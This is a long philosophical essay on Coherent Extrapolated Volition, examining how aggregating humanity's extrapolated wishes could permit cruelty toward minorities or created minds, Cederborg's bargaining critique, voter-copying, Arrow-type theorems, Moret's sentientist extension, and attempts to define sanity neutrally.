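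If opposition counted double, in line with Yudkowsky's optional rules favoring "no", the minority of 20 per cent would need to care only twice as much as the majority to block a rule that permits torture. But if neither side won, an AI that acts only on strong agreement might do nothing, and anyone with enough computing power could still torture the minds he created. To protect those minds, the minority would need a ban, which the majority could block with its own double-strength opposition.

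### Four motives for the same vote

People might support Yudkowsky's rule out of indifference, selfishness, a desire for retribution, or sadism. More knowledge would affect these motives differently. To help tell them apart, we can ask whether a person would be satisfied with an artificial servant or victim that behaved exactly like a conscious one but felt nothing.

A person indifferent to suffering would accept a substitute that feels nothing if it served him equally well. A commenter on Tomasik's essay pointed out that most people value hamburgers, not the suffering of cattle, and that an AI could give them hamburgers without the suffering. The commenter also thought an AI could replace a simulated insect's feelings with an abstract model of its behavior. Someone, apparently Tomasik, replied that future people might not bother if the substitute cost more or made the simulation less faithful.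 More knowledge would change an indifferent person's mind only if he hadn't realized he was causing pain.

A selfish person gives little weight to the people harmed by what benefits him. An unfeeling servant will do if he only wants free labor, but he may want subjects who really adore or fear him, and they would have to be conscious. Knowing exactly how they feel would not by itself give him a reason to care. Still, he doesn't need them to suffer. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about movements such as Nazism and ISIS, one writer argued that people who only want conquest likewise have no motive of their own for inflicting endless pain, and are in principle open to reflection and compromise.

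Someone who wants retribution believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. He wants a victim who is guilty and able to suffer, so he has no reason to torture the newly created minds in Yudkowsky's story, who are innocent. He is a danger to the people he considers guilty, and for a religious or political fanatic that may be anyone who disagrees with him.

Facts can soften some people's wish for retribution, but not everyone's. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which people read about a violent crime. Those who learned that the shooter had a brain tumor blamed him less and favored a milder punishment. But people who believed in pure evil tended to support harsh punishment whether he had a tumor or not. The researchers couldn't tell whether believing in pure evil makes people want to punish,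 or whether people adopt the belief to justify a wish they already have. If the wish comes first, correcting the belief might not change the wish.

A sadist enjoys the suffering itself, whether or not his victim is guilty. More knowledge could make things worse, since a vivid understanding of the victim's pain may be just what he wants. Extrapolation would remove his sadism only if he wished he weren't sadistic, as Fred wished he didn't hate Steve.

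### How many people say they want endless punishment

A survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* provides some direct evidence about retribution. The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, but analyzed only the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked how far people agreed that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". They also asked whether the world should have a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and whether respondents would create such a system if they could.

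Because many people gave inconsistent answers, the researchers focused on those who met three conditions. They scored at least 5 out of 7 for agreement with a statement. They chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel extreme, unbearable pain. They said, in answer to a separate question, that at least 1 per cent of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever. The table gives the percentage who met all three for each statement.

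| Statement | United States, United Kingdom and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the participants said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7 per cent or more. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, which is far more than the number of history's worst murderers.

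Religious belief doesn't explain all of this, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics. Believing in hell is also different from wanting to build one. ChurchLeaders' *Lifeway Research* reports a national survey in which 59 per cent of Americans said that hell is a real place where certain people will be punished forever, and 25 per cent said that even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation. Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* covers a later edition of the survey, in which 57 per cent of more than 3,000 adults said that hell is real. These people are describing what they think God will do. Most believers would probably regard a man-made hell as blasphemous, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions no serious theologian who has proposed one.

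Yudkowsky expected selfishness to stop people from voting themselves into hell, but selfish people may still vote for a hell they expect to escape. Christianity Today describes a survey of 353 undergraduates at a Christian-affiliated university, in which only 13 per cent thought they were more likely than not to go to hell. Those who imagined a harsher hell tended to be confident they weren't going there.

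The evidence about sadism is thinner. In the six-country survey, people who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to want hell created, with a correlation of 0.25 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Wanting hell created correlated slightly more with several measures of fanaticism, between 0.26 and 0.37. A correlation of 0.25 is modest, so many people could want hell created without being especially sadistic. It also doesn't measure how many people would enjoy hurting somebody innocent, which Yudkowsky's scenario requires if sadism is the motive.

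### From stated wishes to extrapolated ones

None of these percentages comes close to 80 or 90. Under a simple count, the people who want to create hell would lose in all six countries, though a cruel minority might still get something by bargaining. But people who don't want to create hell wouldn't necessarily try to stop others from creating it. The survey did not measure how many people would be indifferent, as most of the majority may be in Yudkowsky's scenario.

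The survey is also weak evidence about what people want now. The participants were not a representative sample, some may have rushed through the questions to earn more per hour, and the translated questions may have differed slightly in meaning. The researchers left out almost two thirds of the original sample. Those who remained answered abstract questions about situations they had probably never thought about.

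Extrapolation could make their answers kinder or crueler. Someone who chooses "Forever" on a questionnaire may not have imagined a person who has already burned for a billion years and is no closer to the end. He may also believe that the wicked freely chose to be wicked, and change his mind once he knows what made them that way. But some people hide a wish to see others suffer because they know it would sound bad. An AI that read their minds would find that wish, and extrapolation might leave it in place.

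Even someone who understands the causes of cruelty very well can feel the urge to punish it without limit. Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist known for his compassionate view of human behavior, opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy in which Hitler suffers as though every moment were an eternity in hell. CEV depends on the difference between having such a fantasy and wanting someone to carry it out. If Sapolsky would rather not act on the urge, the extrapolation should discount it. A fanatic who is proud of the same urge gives the AI no such reason to discount it, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics may still endorse their values after idealization.

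A commenter on Tomasik's essay complained that defenders of CEV can answer any unpleasant example by saying that people would want something else if they knew more and were smarter. The complaint is fair unless defenders can say what people would learn and why it would change their wishes. They can do this for people who are indifferent out of ignorance and for some who want retribution, but it is much harder for sadists who like being sadistic.

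### If the victims have no vote

Yudkowsky's main reason for hope was that people wish to be better than they are. He thought most of humanity probably has this wish, which "looks culturally universal". But he called his reasoning about this worthless because it rested on intuition. He added that ordinary people's opinions seldom appear in history books, so the record may make humanity look kinder than it is.

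Even if nearly everyone wishes to be better, they may not all wish to be kinder. A person may want to be braver, more disciplined or more devout. Some fanatics regard compassion as a weakness and violence as a virtue, so becoming more like the people they wish they were would make them more dangerous. Someone can also want to be kind only to certain people. A slaveowner could sincerely wish to be a better father and a more generous friend, and become both, without wanting to free his slaves. The wish to be better protects artificial minds only if people come to think that being good includes caring about them. If they do, this is the most dependable protection, because the people whose wishes count will themselves want those minds to be safe.

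Being kind may also come to require very little sacrifice. One commenter on Tomasik's essay noted that people who buy meat from farms that treat animals terribly also support laws against cruelty to animals. This suggests that many of them care and would choose meat produced without suffering if it cost no more and tasted as good. A superintelligence could probably offer people many such choices. Someone who wants a pleasant life for himself would then have little to gain from exploiting anybody.

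But another commenter observed that abundance can't satisfy two neighbors who each want to be richer than the other. In a forum discussion about fanaticism, Althaus agreed that contests for status could become more common as scarcity declines. He also expected people to disagree more about ultimate values, since they would no longer need to argue about how to create jobs or make things affordable. Abundance also makes cruelty easier, because a person with enough computing power could torture a billion minds as easily as he could make them happy.

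Even when kindness takes few resources, victims who have no vote may still be mistreated if the voters don't care about them at all. Suppose an emperor can run conscious servants on 100 units of computing power or unfeeling ones on 101. He will use the extra unit if he gives any real weight to his servants' suffering, but if he gives it none, he will choose the conscious servants however rich he is. So abundance greatly reduces how much people need to care about others, though not to zero.

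The remaining defense is that victims usually care more than their tormentors. A commenter on Tomasik's essay wasn't much worried about people who value the eternal torture of others, because they don't value it nearly as much as the victims would hate it. This argument is strong if the victims are among the people whose volition CEV extrapolates. Suppose 25 per cent of humanity wants to punish another 1 per cent forever, and nobody else has an opinion. The 1 per cent can prevent it if each of them cares more than 25 times as much as each person who wants to punish them, and people facing endless torture surely would.

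The argument is less secure if nearly everyone wants to torture a few people. The 1 per cent would then have to care more than 99 times as much as the others. They might well, but their safety would depend on how the AI measured strength of feeling and whether it capped how much one person's wishes could count. A supporter of CEV in the same discussion, when asked, said he wouldn't accept such a majority's decision but thought the situation unlikely.

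The newly created minds in Yudkowsky's story can't use this defense. They don't exist when the AI extrapolates people's wishes, so their dread of torture counts only if some voter shares it, and only as much as that voter does. All of the opposition has to come from the minority, who must care more than 4 or 9 times as much as the people who want to create the victims.

A minority might manage that against people with only a mild preference for conscious servants. It would be much harder against people who longed to be God-Emperors, because sympathy tends not to grow with the number of victims. Few people feel a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one. A commenter on Tomasik's essay found it counterintuitive to care so much about the feelings of people too numerous to sympathize with. Extrapolation might correct this in someone who already believes that every victim matters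 equally, since they would want their concern to match the numbers. Someone who doesn't believe this may object only a little more strongly to the torture of a billion minds than to the torture of a thousand.

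## Whose wishes are counted, and how combining them can go wrong

CEV could produce something horrible even if nearly everyone were kind. An AI that extrapolates the wishes of billions of people needs a rule for combining them into one plan, and under some rules a few fanatics can ruin the future for everyone else. Someone also has to decide which beings to extrapolate, and a rule that is fair to all of those included can still do great harm to beings that are left out.

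For combining wishes, Arbital refers to a method that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to help a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces Bostrom's 2009 summary of it. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, and she does what they decide. In CEV, the delegates would represent people's extrapolated wishes instead of theories.

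### Bargaining under an imaginary lottery

If a simple majority decided every vote, delegates with 51 per cent of the seats would have no reason to bargain with the rest. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, therefore have the delegates bargain while believing that a lottery will decide the vote. They expect an option with 10 per cent of the votes to have a 10 per cent chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to offer small groups something.

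Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She gives 40 per cent credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to one on which pigs matter but clams don't, 10 per cent to one on which all animals matter, and 20 per cent to a flat prohibition on pork. Most of the delegates would give up a lot to rule out pork, and those who speak for all animals would do the same to rule out clams. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think she would probably end up eating it.

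The lottery never takes place. After the bargaining, the option with the most votes wins. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. They also avoid the usual name for a related lottery, "random dictator", because the delegate whose vote is drawn may already have promised to vote for a compromise. The name does fit what the delegates expect if talks fail, since they think one of them will be picked at random and get exactly what he wants.

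### What one person in a hundred could extract

That expectation is dangerous if some voters want others to suffer, as Thomas Cederborg (2023) pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagined a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. If talks fail, the fanatics will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise. This isn't a bluff to get a better deal, so the other delegates must bargain as though it might happen.

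Suppose an ordinary person values a good world at 1, nothing at all at 0, and the fanatics' hell at minus 100. If a share p of the population are fanatics, the value to her of letting the talks fail is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p.

This is below zero once p exceeds 1/101, just under 1 per cent. At exactly 1 per cent it is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so her delegate would give up every good thing the future could contain to avoid the lottery. If only half a per cent are fanatics, the lottery is still worth 0.495 to her, so her delegate would give up about half of a good world's value to avoid it. If 2 per cent are, it is worth −1.02, and he would accept a future certain to be worse than nothing to avoid it.

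The fanatics need even fewer members if hell is worse. If hell is h times as bad as a good world is good, they need a share greater than 1/(1 + h).

| Value of hell, where a good world is worth 1 | Share of fanatics that makes the lottery worthless | Number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1 in 101 | About 79 million |
| −10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | About 800,000 |
| −1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | About 8,000 |

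A superintelligence could probably invent torments much worse than minus 100 on this scale, and far more than one person in a hundred chose eternal punishment in the six-country survey. The problem can also arise with small numbers. A reader of Cederborg's post gave the example of five people deciding about cake and spanking, one of whom is a sadist. With one vote in five, he has the others at his mercy once a spanking is more than four times as bad as a cake is good.

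Cederborg expected the two sides to settle on a lesser punishment. The fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for near certainty of a milder one, and the heretics would agree out of fear. Under the milder punishment, the AI could still create 10^15 minds for each heretic, all of whom that heretic cares about as much as possible, and torment them for 10^15 years. The heretic's delegate would accept this if the AI could think of something sufficiently worse.

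This shows the worst deal the heretics would accept, which may be much worse than the one they would get. Suppose 2 per cent are fanatics, and they value the maximum punishment at 1 and a good world at 0. If talks fail, they can expect only 0.02. They gain from any settlement worth more than that to them, so the heretics could hold out for a much lighter punishment. Where the two sides would settle depends on bargaining rules that CEV's definition doesn't supply. But any such settlement rewards people for wanting to hurt others, and the reward grows with the victims' dread. It is also strange to reward the fanatics when, under Newberry and Ord's rules, the other 98 per cent would easily win the vote that actually takes place.

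Yudkowsky conceded the point in his 2023 note on Arbital, where he also advised present-day humans against implementing CEV at all. He blamed the random-dictator rule combined with what he calls negative skew, which means that the same resources can do someone far more harm than good. If 1 per cent of people sincerely wanted hell for everyone else, he wrote, they could "steal the entire future". He added that anybody who can't reliably see this problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't smart enough to implement CEV. He gave up this way of starting the bargaining but didn't conclude that every way of combining wishes has the same flaw.

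### Changing what happens if talks fail

The negotiators' baseline is the result they expect if they can't agree. Designers could choose a different baseline, such as letting the majority have its way. Cederborg noted that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

They could instead divide the universe's resources equally. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar idea for charity, in which a donor who is unsure about morality splits her money among causes in proportion to her confidence in the theories that recommend them. Equal shares prevent anyone from winning everything, as someone could in a lottery, but they can leave an ordinary person just as badly off. If 1 per cent of people use their 1 per cent of the resources to torment the rest, and each unit does a hundred times as much harm as it could do good, an ordinary person is left with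 0.99 − 1, or −0.01 again. Dividing resources helps only if nobody may use his share against other people, and even under that rule a fanatic might create new victims.

The baseline could also be that the AI shuts down. This is close to Yudkowsky's original design, in which the AI acts only on strong agreement. A fanatic could then withhold benefits but couldn't threaten anyone with hell. If the agreement had to be unanimous, though, he could block a cure for cancer until others met his demands. The people with most to lose from a shutdown, such as the sick and the very poor, would be least able to refuse him. Lowering the requirement to 99 per cent would remove the veto of any group smaller than 1 per cent, including a group of people the AI's action would harm.

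### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg proposed a different remedy, limiting which wishes the AI takes into account. The AI would ignore a wish about Ruth unless the wish expressed concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI considering it. Everyone else would have the same protection. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to see Ruth in hell, and her delegate would have no reason to offer them concessions for dropping it.

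He argued that Ruth lacks this protection under any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV, because billions of people outweigh her in deciding which wishes about her the AI adopts. He considered that risk a decisive reason for her to oppose such an AI. He described individual influence as necessary for a safe design but didn't claim it was enough.

A defender of CEV can reply that a group may want its members to be safe, so humanity's extrapolated wishes might include Cederborg's rule, much as Yudkowsky expected them to include a bill of rights. But Ruth would then be safe only if enough other people wanted her to be, and Cederborg wants the protection in place before anyone adds up the wishes. His rule is therefore a moral judgment that the programmers write in themselves, though it is easier to defend than most because almost everybody has a selfish reason to accept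 it.

It is hard to say which wishes are "about" Ruth. Omar might want nobody to eat meat, or want the valley where she lives to return to forest, or want to be richer than all his neighbors. If these are wishes about Ruth, she can block a large part of what other people want. If they aren't, she may also be unable to block the wish of a fanatic who wants a universe full of screaming but doesn't care whether she is in it.

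"Concern for her well-being" is no clearer. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that burning Ruth will save her soul. Extrapolation would correct him if he is wrong about souls, but it might not correct someone who thinks that suffering ennobles people, because that person may know all the facts and still have a different idea of a good life.

The rule could also protect the wrong person. Suppose Steve wants to create conscious minds and torture them. Ruth's wish to stop him is about Steve, but it isn't for his benefit and he wouldn't approve of it, so on a strict reading the AI must ignore it. The minds' wishes about themselves would count if they already had a say, but they have no wishes before Steve creates them. Designers could add that wishes to protect third parties always count, but then the inquisitor would claim that his wish counts because it protects Ruth's children from heresy.

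Cederborg claimed only that any ordinary reading of his terms would prevent the hell in his example, and this seems right. Problems arise with everyday wishes about how other people live and victims who don't exist yet.

### Making more voters

Today, people can add voters to their side only by having children or persuading others. A mind that runs on a computer could copy itself in minutes. Suppose one fanatic among 8 billion people makes 80 million copies of a working simulation of his brain, and all of them want what he wants. If each copy counts as a person, fanatics make up about 1 in 101 of the population, which is enough to make the lottery worthless to everyone else in the first row of the table.

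Fixing the list of voters on a certain date would prevent this, and CEV does so by extrapolating only humans now alive. But anyone who knew the date in advance would have a reason to copy himself beforehand, and somebody would have to decide whether a simulated human is a human. A fixed list also excludes every new mind, including those not created to win votes.

The copies could instead share a single vote. That seems fair when they are first made and all alike. After twenty years of separate lives, they might differ as much as twins do, and each could reasonably demand a separate vote. Granting those votes would reward the person who made the copies. Each new mind could instead take its vote out of its maker's share, so that nobody gains by copying. But parents don't lose part of their vote when they have a child, and if they did, people from large families would count for less than only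 children.

A rule aimed only at copies would not stop a determined cheat for long, since he could create minds that differ from him in every way except how they vote. The AI might detect this by reading his intentions, but it would then be judging which reasons for creating a person are legitimate, and people disagree about that too.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several theorems show that no method of combining people's preferences can have every property we would like. Newberry and Ord describe the simplest case using moral theories, but it works just as well with people. Three groups of equal size might disagree about what to do with a distant galaxy. The first ranks forests first, then cities, then leaving it empty. The second ranks cities first, then leaving it empty, then forests. The third ranks leaving it empty first, then forests, then cities. Two thirds prefer forests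 to cities, two thirds prefer cities to leaving it empty, and two thirds prefer leaving it empty to forests, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

An AI that made these choices one pair at a time could keep undoing its own work. Newberry and Ord note that a series of separate votes can leave everyone worse off than some other series would have. A single vote on everything avoids this but is far too complicated for people. The complexity matters less for a superintelligence, and Cederborg's example already assumes a single vote, on what kind of AI should come next.

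The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result in 1951. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's preference between two options doesn't depend on how people rank a third.
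- No single person always gets his way.

CEV can avoid this result because it doesn't need a complete ranking. An AI that favored one option over another only when everybody did would satisfy all four conditions, but it would leave most pairs of options unranked. Requiring strong agreement rather than unanimity lets the AI rank more options, but brings back some of the difficulties.

Arrow's rules also use only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. A commenter on the forum post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) suggested that a theorem by John Harsanyi is more relevant. Harsanyi assumed that each person and the group make consistent choices under risk, and that the group follows any unanimous preference. It follows that the value of an outcome to the group is a weighted sum of its values to the individuals.

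Adding up values deals well with Cederborg's fanatics. Suppose 99 ordinary people and one fanatic have equal weight, and each ordinary person values a good world at 1 and hell at −100. If the fanatic values the good world at 0, its total is 99. Hell's total is −9,900 plus whatever the fanatic thinks it is worth, so he would have to value it at more than 9,999 for it to win. Threats wouldn't help him, because adding up values involves no bargaining.

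Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, however, or provide a way to put different people's feelings on one scale. Without a common scale, knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help much, because a result similar to Arrow's still holds, as Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved. Designers who add up wishes therefore have to decide how much each person counts, and they can't derive that from the wishes themselves.

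Voters can also often gain by misstating their preferences. An AI that reads minds would catch people who lied, but not people who had made themselves truly hold the preferences they would otherwise have faked. For example, a group that knew intense wishes would count for more could raise its children to feel its wishes intensely.

Theorems about population ethics show that a single person's convictions can also conflict. Many people believe that adding happy lives to the world doesn't make it worse, and that it is better for a population to be both more equal and better off in total. They also deny that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. These beliefs can't all be true if "better than" is consistent, and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved stronger results of this kind. Extrapolated people would notice the conflict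 and have to give something up. If they gave up different things, they would disagree about how many people to create.

These theorems give us reason to doubt that designers can find a perfectly neutral procedure and leave every moral choice to the people they extrapolate. None of them shows that CEV would turn out badly, since a method can violate one of Arrow's conditions in some imaginable case and still give everyone a wonderful life.

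### Moret's case for including every sentient being

CEV as Yudkowsky defined it gives zero weight to the wishes of animals, artificial minds and people not yet born, because it leaves them out of the extrapolation base. Adrià Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that they should all be included. Under his alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI would do what all present and future sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences, would agree that they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions.

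His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Sentience is enough to make a being matter morally, and we should take into account any being with a non-negligible chance of having it.
2. If the AI leaves out a group, that group's interests count only as far as those inside the base care about them.
3. Humans would probably care less about other sentient beings, even on reflection, than any group of humans would care about the rest of humanity.
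4. There is therefore a non-negligible chance that CEV would cause or allow suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth.
5. Such suffering would be so bad that even a small chance of it matters a great deal.
6. So we have very strong moral reasons to extrapolate all sentient beings instead, if we could do it successfully.

Moret supports the second premise by imagining an AI that extrapolates only the volition of men, or only that of the chief executive of the company that built it. Hardly anyone would accept the risk that men would not care enough about women, even though they might turn out to care about women as much as about themselves. He thinks we should be just as unwilling to take that risk with animals. For the third premise, he points to factory farming, in which humans inflict terrible suffering on animals for taste. If men had treated women that way, an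 AI that extrapolated only men's volition would look much more dangerous.

He also thinks other sentient beings are easier to harm on a vast scale. Digital minds would be easy to copy. Wild animals can go on suffering for millions of years without anyone keeping them that way, whereas human victims would resist or try to escape. And people may not realize that an insect or a program is suffering.

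Under Moret's proposal, the forests that Ruth objected to would be much less likely to last. Humanity might still send wild animals to a million planets, but once the animals existed, the AI would extrapolate their wishes too. He expects their wish to avoid terrible suffering to be so strong that the AI would almost certainly prevent that suffering.

He doesn't conclude that anyone should try to build such an AI. An attempt that nearly succeeded could be worse than CEV, for instance if the AI valued digital minds and created huge numbers of them but failed to detect their pain. An error that reversed its goal would make it pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wants. Promoting the proposal might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

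### Why stop at living humans?

Yudkowsky replies on Arbital that the programmers could be wrong about animals. If they mistakenly leave mammals out of the base, extrapolated humans can correct the error by deciding to include them, but programmers who mistakenly put mammals in may never be able to take them out.

This works if humans would correct the error. Yudkowsky adds that if they wouldn't, including animals wasn't right. That step relies on his account of rightness, which a moral realist would reject. Moret says his own proposal is compatible with realism.

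Yudkowsky also warns that animals could have bizarre extrapolated wishes. They might outvote humans and choose a world in which today's animals rule as God-Emperors over other, suffering animals. Moret admits that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want, but he argues that any animal's strongest wish would be to escape extreme suffering, so the victims' wishes would outweigh the predators'.

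His answer is more convincing about suffering than about everything else. There are probably more than a billion insects for every human, and if many of them are sentient and count equally, human wishes about art or religion would hardly affect the result. A squirrel would also have to change far more than Ruth before it could have an opinion about galaxies, so it is even less clear that the opinion would be the squirrel's own. Designers could avoid much of this by forbidding the AI to let animals suffer severely, instead of asking what animals would want after ten thousand years of thought. They would then be writing a moral rule into the AI, as Cederborg's remedy also requires.

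Yudkowsky points out that the people who build the AI could use these first two replies to justify extrapolating only their own wishes, since they might be wrong to include everyone else, and everyone else's wishes might contain something horrible. So he relies mainly on a third reply, about fairness among humans. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. Others may think it unfair for the programmers to settle the matter in advance, and the programmers have no special reason to side with one group.

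Arbital's assurance that a few determined vegans could protect animals relies on the same parliament that Cederborg criticized. A small group has power there because others must make concessions to it, whether its members are vegans or fanatics. If a shutdown replaced the lottery, the fanatics would lose their threat, but the vegans would lose leverage too. They could reject a plan that hurt animals, but they couldn't make the AI stop people who hurt animals on their own.

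Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that "everyone alive now" is a Schelling point, an option people can all settle on because it stands out. This group includes everyone who could protest at being left out. He excludes the dead because they can't protest. It might be nice to extrapolate the physicist Leo Szilard, for example, but living people can choose to do that. Sapient aliens elsewhere in the universe aren't here to protest either, and Yudkowsky thinks many of them may have wishes as foreign to us as those of a parasitic wasp.

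Yudkowsky includes babies and uncontacted tribes, even though they can't protest being left out. He says that ignoring powerless living people seems more like being a jerk than ignoring the dead does, that these people will be present in the future, and that their relatives might take offense. Moret replies that ignoring powerless animals is just as unfair, and that they can also be present in the future. He adds that if people had drawn the line by what felt natural a few centuries ago, they would have left out many humans.

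A commenter on Arbital questions whether living humans are the obvious group to count. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive, but Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes the AI could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow present influence. Dennis wants to include all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. The commenter thinks none of these options is obvious enough to settle the argument. If the aim is to prevent a fight over the AI, the natural choice might be to give each person just enough influence to remove any reason to fight. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, who are the people best placed to cause trouble.

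The two reasons for counting all living humans lead to different rules. A desire for peace favors giving more weight to the powerful, while a desire for fairness favors including beings with no power at all. Equal votes for living humans are a compromise between them, and a reasonable one if the alternative is a fight. But a compromise made to keep the peace doesn't protect animals such as chickens, because nobody needs to make peace with them.

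### Minds that don't exist yet

Artificial minds are a harder case than animals because there is less evidence about whether they feel anything. Anthropic's constitution treats Claude's moral status as an open question. Moret would include any entity with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. His argument that some chance of harm is worse than none is a good reason to treat such entities carefully, but giving them votes is riskier. Suppose there are 8 trillion programs, each with a 1 per cent chance of being sentient, and the AI gives each a hundredth of a vote. Together they would have 80 billion votes, ten times as many as humanity, even though possibly none of them feels anything.

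Future people and future digital minds pose another problem, because the AI's actions affect which of them will exist. If the AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create trillions of simple minds that want only for a certain light to stay on, and then satisfy nearly everyone by keeping the light on. Moret rejects this version of his proposal. Under his rule, the AI serves the beings who exist at each moment and includes new ones only once they exist. He expects the beings already included not to want many newcomers with worthless wishes, because they know that newcomers will get a say.

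That stops the AI from choosing its own voters, but existing voters could do much the same. A coalition large enough to get its way might create millions of minds that agreed with it, and so make sure it never lost. Future people would also get a say too late to change irreversible decisions, such as how their ancestors had divided the galaxies.

Moret's rule gives new beings the most protection when they hate what is happening to them. It gives much less to digital servants whose makers designed them to want only to serve. Such a servant might know everything the AI knows, think for a thousand years and still ask to keep serving, and its vote would count in favor of making more servants like it.

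## Whether sanity can be defined without assuming what one should want

Fanatics who would torture heretics, and emperors who would torture minds they had created, sound insane to most people. One possible repair to coherent extrapolated volition is therefore to count only what sane people would want, which requires a definition of sanity. The AI could leave insane people out of the extrapolation base, so they would have no say. Or it could keep everyone in the base and extrapolate them toward sanity, which would give the AI one more way of changing them.

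If the programmers define sane people as people who don't want to torture anyone, they exclude the torturers, but they also write a moral rule into the AI. This definition is loaded, because it sounds medical and neutral but contains a judgment about what people should want. To avoid that judgment, the programmers need a formal condition, which concerns only how a person's wishes fit together or how she came to have them. Finding a formal condition that also excludes the torturers is difficult.

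### Consistent and well informed

Economists and decision theorists usually call people rational if their preferences are consistent. If Ruth prefers peace to a truce and a truce to war, she should prefer peace to war. And if two gambles are identical except that one might bring peace where the other might bring war, she should prefer the first. If we add that her beliefs about the world must be true, we have a definition of sanity that doesn't require her to want anything in particular.

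Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, a review of Christine Korsgaard's lectures on Kantian ethics, imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. This Caligula can know exactly what his victims feel, plan perfectly and never contradict himself, so he would pass a test of sanity that required only knowledge, good planning and consistency.

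No stricter test of consistency would exclude him. Suppose a function *u* gives the value Ruth places on each outcome, and she always chooses the option with the highest expected value. Someone who does the same with −*u* has the reverse of all her preferences and is exactly as consistent. If she ranks peace above a truce and a truce above war, he ranks war first and peace last. A test based only on whether a person's preferences are consistent with one another must therefore accept both people or neither.

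An AI that counted only consistent people would include Caligula but exclude some harmless people. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experimenters can produce circular preferences like these by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. It would be silly to refuse to help such a person, since we could let him choose from all three toppings at once, work out which one he would enjoy most, or just make sure that the pizza isn't poisoned.

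Correcting people's beliefs is not entirely neutral, because beliefs and wishes can be hard to separate. A man might have spent forty years on a mistaken theory of physics, with friendships and ambitions that all depend on it. If the AI corrected his belief, he might become a real physicist, a bitter recluse or a contented gardener. The facts of physics don't determine which of these futures reflects what he wants now.

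Derek Parfit described a stranger failure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain next Wednesday. He doesn't believe that Tuesday's pain will hurt less or that someone else will feel it, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational even though it involves no false belief.

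A rule against preferences that depend on arbitrary lines might exclude Parfit's man, but we can't say which lines are arbitrary without saying what people have reason to care about. Parfit also imagined someone who cares about other people's suffering only if they are within a mile of him, which seems just as arbitrary. But many people care more about suffering inside their own country's borders, and people who keep the Sabbath treat one day of the week differently from the others.

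Sharon Street, the constructivist, argued that a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays needn't be irrational once we picture him in detail. Her character, Indy, goes through a regular cycle in which he becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and the detachment happens to come on Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, objects that Indy is then responding to how the pain feels, not to the day. If he lost track of time in a dungeon, he could notice his detachment and infer that it was Tuesday.

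To isolate the preference about Tuesdays, the post imagines a machine that gives Indy exactly the same experience whatever the day, even if it has to make him think Tuesday is Wednesday. He must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering on Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering on Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable. The post concludes that real indifference to Tuesdays is intuitively as irrational as ever.

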